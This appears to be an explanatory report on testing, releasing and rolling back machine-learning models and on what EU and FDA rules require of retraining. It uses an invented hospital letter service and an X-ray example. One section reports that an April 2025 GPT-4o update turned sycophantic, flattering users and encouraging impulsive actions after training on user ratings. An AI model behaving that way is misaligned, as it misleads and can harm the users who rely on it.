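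Neither method would be enough for the letter service. Keeping the share of accepted letters at 70% would keep the nurses' workload steady, but it would not guarantee the same error rate among accepted letters, because that also depends on how well the new scores separate errors from correct results. To control that rate, the team has to choose the threshold again using newly labelled letters that it did not use for training.

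### Running in parallel, then releasing gradually

Tests on stored data can miss faults in the live product, such as an input field that arrives in a different format. Uber therefore requires a test on past production data and, for many models, a shadow test. In a shadow test, the new model processes the same live inputs as the current one, and the software records its outputs without using them. By October 2025, more than 75% of Uber's critical real-time uses had shadow tests, and the company planned to reach 100% by the end of the year.

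In the letter service, a shadow test would also let nurses compare the two models' accuracy by reading only the letters on which Model B and the old model disagree, about 700 a day. Because there are only two labels, exactly one model is right on each of them. Reading these letters won't reveal errors that both models make, so the service still needs its audit sample. A shadow test also can't show how people would respond to the new outputs, since nobody sees them.

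The next step is a gradual release, often called a canary release. Suppose the service sends 5% of its daily letters, or 500, to the new model, which accepts 350 of them. If it gets 10% of those 350 wrong, patients receive 35 wrong labels a day instead of the 700 they would receive after a full release. Auditing 120 of the accepted letters would almost certainly expose a fault that large.

Uber also starts with a small share of live traffic. The limits that trigger its automatic rollback work well for detecting crashes, slow responses and overloaded processors. They can miss a wrong label that arrives quickly unless the software also has correct answers to compare it with.

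Uber scores each group of models on whether its teams use safeguards, including recent tests on stored data, shadow tests, code tests and performance monitoring. The company says it now finds faults within hours that once lasted for days. It doesn't report how many incidents occurred before and after the changes, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

One experiment suggests that canary releases can do more harm than good. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tests a system that sends 20% of cases to the new model until the correct answers are known for enough of them, then sends it all cases for a second test. The system did better without this canary on 11 of 13 streams. The canary had rejected many new models that would have improved accuracy, and each test delayed the useful ones.

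But that comparison counted one retraining as no worse than one wrong prediction, and treated all errors as equally harmful. For the letter service, a retraining costs as much as 4,000 wrong labels, and a bad release could delay treatment for many patients at once. Removing the canary test also removed rollback, because the system could roll back only during that test. The result is a good argument against rejecting a model on a small, noisy sample, but not against releasing gradually where errors are dangerous.

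### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

A gradual release protects users only if the team measures what has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure of this kind. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

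The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often prefer an agreeable answer, so the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

OpenAI's tests of the update on stored questions generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because, like the new reward, it partly measured whether people liked the answers.

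The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

Rollback worked here because the update had caused the problem and the older model still worked. It was not immediate, though, and about five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the withdrawal. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, and give more weight to testers' judgment even when the numbers look good.

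### When rollback can't help

Rollback removes faults introduced by a new model, but it doesn't help when the world has changed, because the older model was trained on even older data. If a new guideline makes a routine complaint urgent, every earlier version of the letter service's model will still classify it as routine. The team can check whether rollback would help by running the old version on recent letters that nurses have already labelled, which takes an hour.

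Returning to the old version also requires that it still exist. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* describes software that saves computing resources by retiring models left unused beyond a set period. A team that uses such a system should exempt the version it intends to fall back on, and keep that version's threshold and input format.

After a rollback, a team may want to pause retraining to avoid repeating the same mistake. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* describes a flexible pause that ends early if corrupted inputs caused the rollback and the inputs are clean again. In a data stream built to test this, the correct outputs changed soon after a burst of corrupted data. A fixed pause blocked retraining through that change in all 30 runs, while the flexible pause had always ended before it. Accuracy was 67.0% with the flexible pause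 and 62.5% with the fixed one. The two did equally well on an earlier stream with different timing, so the benefit depends on a real change following the corruption.

### Products that call a provider's model

Teams that use a provider's language model often can't retrain it, and many teams that are able to retrain it choose not to. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that a customised model may need costly retraining whenever the provider releases a new version.

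Changing the prompt is usually the quickest remedy. The letter service could add a description of the new form and a few labelled examples to its prompt within a day, for far less than the 200,000 that retraining costs. OpenAI made this kind of repair with its late-night change to GPT-4o's system prompt. But a prompt affects every letter, so new wording can break cases that the old wording handled. The team should compare the new prompt with the previous one on old and new letters, as it would for a retrained model, and keep the previous prompt so it can switch back.

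If the model looks up facts in a collection of documents, the team can update the documents instead of retraining. This works well for a new guideline, because the team only has to add the new text and remove the old. If both versions remain, the model may receive the wrong one. Replacing the retriever, the part that finds relevant documents, is a larger change. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures how such a replacement causes failures on individual questions that the previous retriever handled, so a better average isn't enough to approve the new retriever.

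Pinning the product to a fixed version of the model prevents unexpected updates but leaves existing errors in place, and it works only while the provider keeps that version running. Switching to a different model can correct errors that no prompt can fix, but the new model may respond differently to the same instructions and score its answers on a different scale. The service would have to compare the two models letter by letter, run them in parallel and choose its threshold again.

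## What regulators ask of fallbacks and retraining

For some products, the team can't decide alone whether a retrained model is good enough to release. The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale. Neither sets a single confidence threshold or accepted error rate for all products, so anyone judging a product has to ask how its maker chose these values.

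### Which EU duties apply now

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

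The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics, education and hiring. It is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The later date would apply to the invented letter service if it counted as a medical device that needs outside approval.

The postponed parts include the accuracy and oversight rules described below and the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The Omnibus did not postpone the rule on reassessing changed systems, but that rule has little effect until the high-risk definitions apply. The Act's bans on certain practices and its rules for general-purpose models already apply, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

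Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Neither this provision nor the recital explaining it states whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change. If it does, the exemption gives makers a reason not to retrain an outdated model.

### Accuracy, fail-safe plans and feedback loops

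Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The maker must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

The article doesn't mention coverage, and without it a stated accuracy is hard to interpret. The maker of the letter service could state an accuracy of 94% for all labels, or 99% for the labels accepted at a threshold of 0.95. Both figures are true, but the second excludes the 3,000 letters a day that nurses have to read. A hospital considering the service should ask for the error rate among accepted labels, the coverage, and the number of checked letters used to calculate them.

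High-risk systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article lets makers achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans but doesn't require any particular fallback. The hospital therefore has to ask what happens to a withheld letter, who reads it and how long it waits.

Makers of systems that keep learning in use must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The letter service would create this feedback loop if it trained on its own unchecked labels, so a hospital could ask where the training labels came from. The article also requires protection, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

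Article 9(8) also requires makers to test their systems against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, as Yorke (2026) notes in *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services*. These are standards for passing a test, so a maker can meet them without using a confidence threshold in the product.

### Human oversight

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this task must be able to:

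- understand the system's limits and notice anomalies or unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's outputs
- interpret the outputs correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to check individual outputs only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses. Arshid and colleagues read the Act more strictly, as requiring a person in the loop for every high-risk system.

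Nurses in the letter service can override any label they see, but they see only the withheld letters, so they couldn't correct the errors that the new printed form caused. An audit sample would have revealed those errors, but Article 14 doesn't mention audit samples.

According to Yorke, other articles require the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to suspend use under specified risk conditions.

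Makers also need a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The Act originally let the European Commission impose a common template for these plans, but the Omnibus removed that power so that makers could tailor monitoring to their organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Unless a technical standard specifies the size of an audit sample, makers will probably choose it themselves.

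### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, the maker does this assessment itself, without an outside body.

Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Recital 128 gives the examples of a new operating system or software architecture that may affect compliance, and a new intended purpose. If the letter service began to decide which patients get an appointment at all, instead of how soon, it would need a new assessment even if the model had not changed.

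Changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the maker had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The recital describes these systems as adapting automatically, which fits a model that updates itself after every case better than one that developers retrain twice a year. The EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

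A maker that expects to retrain should therefore write down the method, the tests and the limits of the change before the first assessment. If it starts planning only when accuracy drops, it may have to repeat the assessment while the faulty model is still in use.

### What the FDA asks for in advance

The FDA has a more detailed procedure for planned changes. A company that wants to change an authorised device significantly would often have to make a new submission to the agency. It can avoid this for changes described in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

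1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker plans.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release them. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

Rollback is part of the update procedures. The FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance keeps the same three parts. Both versions are recommendations, so a maker may use another approach that satisfies the law. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker can skip a new submission only for changes that follow the plan.

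*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the makers of Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained it under an authorised plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom the software correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. Before release, the makers also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse for any of the subgroups they tested.

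### A plan for an X-ray classifier

Suppose a company sells software that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, so that radiologists read them first. The company expects hospitals to buy new scanners and wants to retrain the model on images from those scanners. The figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the plan | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the same network on images from new scanners. The patients (adults) and the purpose stay the same. |
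| Data | Two radiologists label each image, and a third settles disagreements. No patient appears in both training and test data. |
| Retraining | Keep the old images in the training set. Choose the new confidence threshold on labelled images kept apart from the test set. |
| Testing | The 95% lower bounds must be above 88% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity. For each scanner type, the results must rule out a fall in sensitivity of 5 points or more. |
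| Release and rollback | Run both versions side by side for two weeks, then start with one hospital. Return to the old version if the new one misses more than 15 of the first 100 confirmed collapsed lungs. |
| Impact | The benefit is fewer missed cases on new scanners. The main risk is worse results on older ones. |

The retrained model flags 465 of the 500 collapsed lungs in the test set, or 93%. The lower bound is about 91%, so the model passes the overall sensitivity test. It also passes the specificity test.

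The test for portable scanners goes less well. The test set contains only 80 collapsed lungs photographed with them, and each version finds 74. The new version finds four that the old one missed and misses four that the old one found. The measured change is zero, but with eight disagreements in 80 cases, the margin of error is roughly

1.645 × √8 / 80 ≈ 0.058.

The results are therefore consistent with a fall of up to 5.8 points, and the model fails the test even though it found as many cases as before. The company has to collect more images before it can release the model under the plan, and it could have calculated how many before writing the plan. If the two versions are equally good and continue to disagree on 10% of cases, it needs about 250 portable-scanner images of collapsed lungs for an 80% chance of passing.

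The plan should also limit how many retrained models the company may try on the same test set, or require fresh test images for each attempt.

The rollback rule is very unlikely to be triggered by accident. If the new version really misses 7% of collapsed lungs, the chance of more than 15 misses in 100 cases is well under 1%. If it misses 20%, the rule triggers a rollback about 87% of the time. To count the misses, radiologists must still read the unflagged X-rays and report any collapsed lungs they find.

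This plan would not cover some changes, such as using the software on children, adding a second disease, or letting it clear X-rays without a radiologist. The FDA's ordinary rules for modified devices would apply to these changes, which are large enough that they would probably need a new submission. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the 2025 guidance explains when a modification still requires a new submission and includes a decision flowchart.

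### How many devices have a plan

There is no reliable total of AI medical devices authorised with a predetermined change control plan. The best available count covers only 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised that year, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology.

The 168 may not include every device from that year. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list up to June 2026, with an average of 279 a year since 2023, but did not count plans. The share may also have risen, because the FDA published its first final guidance on plans for AI devices only in December 2024. A plan gives permission to retrain, so the 16.7% doesn't measure how many makers have released a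 retrained model.

### Who chooses the numbers

In the United States, the maker proposes the tests and limits in its plan, and the FDA reviews them. In the EU, the maker chooses the tests and limits and, for most Annex III uses, also judges whether the system meets them.

Technical standards could narrow that choice. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a system built to an official "harmonised" standard meets the corresponding requirements. But Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to European Parliament Research. That standard covers quality management, so makers still have no harmonised standard for accuracy.

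Yorke examined 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave organisations to make important choices about measures and acceptance thresholds. One UK testing framework gives an illustrative threshold, which is met when reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The study covers only the documents' contents, so it can't show how well organisations check their systems in practice.

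### The case for leaving thresholds open

No single threshold suits every product, because the consequences of errors and the burden of review vary. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for making safeguards proportionate to risk. Yorke likewise accepts that knowledge of a particular task can justify leaving choices to the organisation.

A confidence threshold written into law would also have different effects in different products. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight setups that differed in details such as the wording of the instructions. A simulated review rule flagged every output that scored below 0.99. It flagged 0.9% of outputs with one setup and 41.0% with another, although accuracy was between 68.2% and 70.3% for all eight.

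The version that flagged 0.9% shows that a team can follow a threshold rule exactly and still send almost nothing to reviewers. In that version, the model reasoned step by step before answering. The software may have read the score from a word before the final answer, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident.

### The case against

The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define an appropriate level of accuracy. This vagueness makes the requirement hard to enforce, because a maker that chooses its own measure can choose one that makes its product look good.

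In Yorke's experiment, the default version's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0% when the test included only the 908 questions on which all eight versions agreed, although no labels changed. The shared label still differed from the human coders' label on 191 of those questions. The legal passages Yorke examined don't specifically address selecting test questions this way.

The same study suggests that human review can offer less assurance than it seems to. A product could truthfully claim that a person reviews its uncertain outputs even if the outputs that skip review are hardly more accurate than its outputs overall. With the default version, the 0.99 rule flagged 36.0% of outputs, and the rest were 83.6% accurate, so the flagged outputs included many of the errors. With step-by-step reasoning, the outputs that skipped review were 68.7% accurate, compared with 68.5% for all outputs.

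Reviewers may also miss errors in the outputs they receive, as the radiologists did when an AI system's suggestions were wrong. Yorke cites research by Green arguing that oversight policies often rely on untested assumptions about what reviewers can do. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft Act for putting little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring overseers to be competent and trained, but a training certificate doesn't show how many wrong labels a nurse catches.

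These objections make a stronger case for stricter reporting than for a universal threshold. Yorke suggests that regulators could use guidance to ask organisations to report how much outputs vary across repeated runs and reasonable setups, which cases they left out of their tests, and how they choose outputs for review. For the letter service, a regulator could also require the hospital to report the accepted error rate with its upper bound, the coverage, and the share of planted errors that nurses catch. The hospital could still choose its own threshold, but it would have to measure what reviewers catch before describing a review queue as a safeguard.
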